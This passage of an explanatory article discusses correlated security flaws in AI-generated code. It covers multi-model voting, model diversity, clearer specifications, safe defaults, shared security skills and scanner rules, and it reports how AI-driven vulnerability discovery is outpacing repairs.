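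The experiment covered all kinds of errors, not just security flaws. The errors were also planted, so the experiment can't show whether Claude is especially likely to miss its own mistakes.

### Different models for different programs

Using several models when code is first written can also make failures less correlated. Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing models made voting more effective, though the gain was far smaller than it would have been if the models had failed independently. Ron and colleagues consider their results the strongest evidence yet that voting between agents' programs is useful.

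Voting between several versions of a program works better for calculations than for security. Three versions of a website may all return the right page to ordinary visitors while sharing an injection flaw. Even if only one version is vulnerable and its output is rejected by majority vote, an attacker may already have used it to copy or delete data. Running three versions also costs about three times as much as running one.

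A more realistic option is for different organisations to use different models. This could limit how many programs the same attack can compromise, though it wouldn't make any one program safer. The benefit depends on the weakness. In SusVibes, even within one type of weakness, which model was safer varied with the kind of application. For log injection, changing models achieves almost nothing because nearly every model writes the same flaw. The harm from changing to a less secure model could also outweigh the benefit of variety.

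Clearer requirements might reduce both effects. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures in agents' programs to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) cites earlier research with human programmers in which stable specifications and better training greatly reduced failures on the same inputs. A specification that says which customers may see an invoice makes it less likely that every model will omit the access check.

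### Fixing many programs at once

Uniformity can also help defenders. The clearest evidence comes from de Moura and colleagues' tests of digital signatures, in which one design decision in a Python package protected the output of nearly every model.

Turning on row-level security by default at Supabase could also have protected Lovable's customers. A site with no access rules would then have failed to load its data, and its owner would have noticed. Safe defaults work particularly well when the unsafe alternative gives no sign that anything is wrong.

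Shared instructions can have a similar reach. The software company Red Hat has published more than 130 security skills that coding assistants can load while writing, testing and checking code. Improving one skill can benefit every project that loads the current version, but copies made earlier will keep the old text, as happened with react-codeshift.

A new scanner rule can find the same flaw in every program scanned with it. It should work especially well if models keep writing the flaw in nearly the same way, since human programmers vary more in how they write it. A model's developer can also train the next version to avoid a common flaw, which helps everyone who uses that version. Such fixes remove the most widely shared flaws first, so they can reduce the correlation between programs' flaws as well as the total number of flaws.

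Updating a model does not change code already in use, and that code can also influence what the new model writes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest models in Sun and colleagues' experiment, still wrote less secure code when the project contained insecure examples. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend repairing known flaws before giving an agent new work in the same project.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

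AI has made it much easier to find flaws. More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, roughly the same share as before.

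A flaw enters the record when someone reports it, so this increase doesn't measure how many flaws AI has written. Many of the flaws AI now finds may be years old, and if defenders repair them, a higher count can mean software is becoming safer.

Repairs are not keeping up, though. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The fixed flaws are about 4% of the total. Some reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger didn't yet show. But a maintainer still has to confirm each report, write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything, and publish it, and users then have to install it.

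Flaws that a model has repeated across unrelated applications are likely to be even harder to eliminate, because no single maintainer can fix them all. One scanner rule might find 1,000 copies in a day, but 1,000 owners have to fix them, and some of those owners can't read the code.
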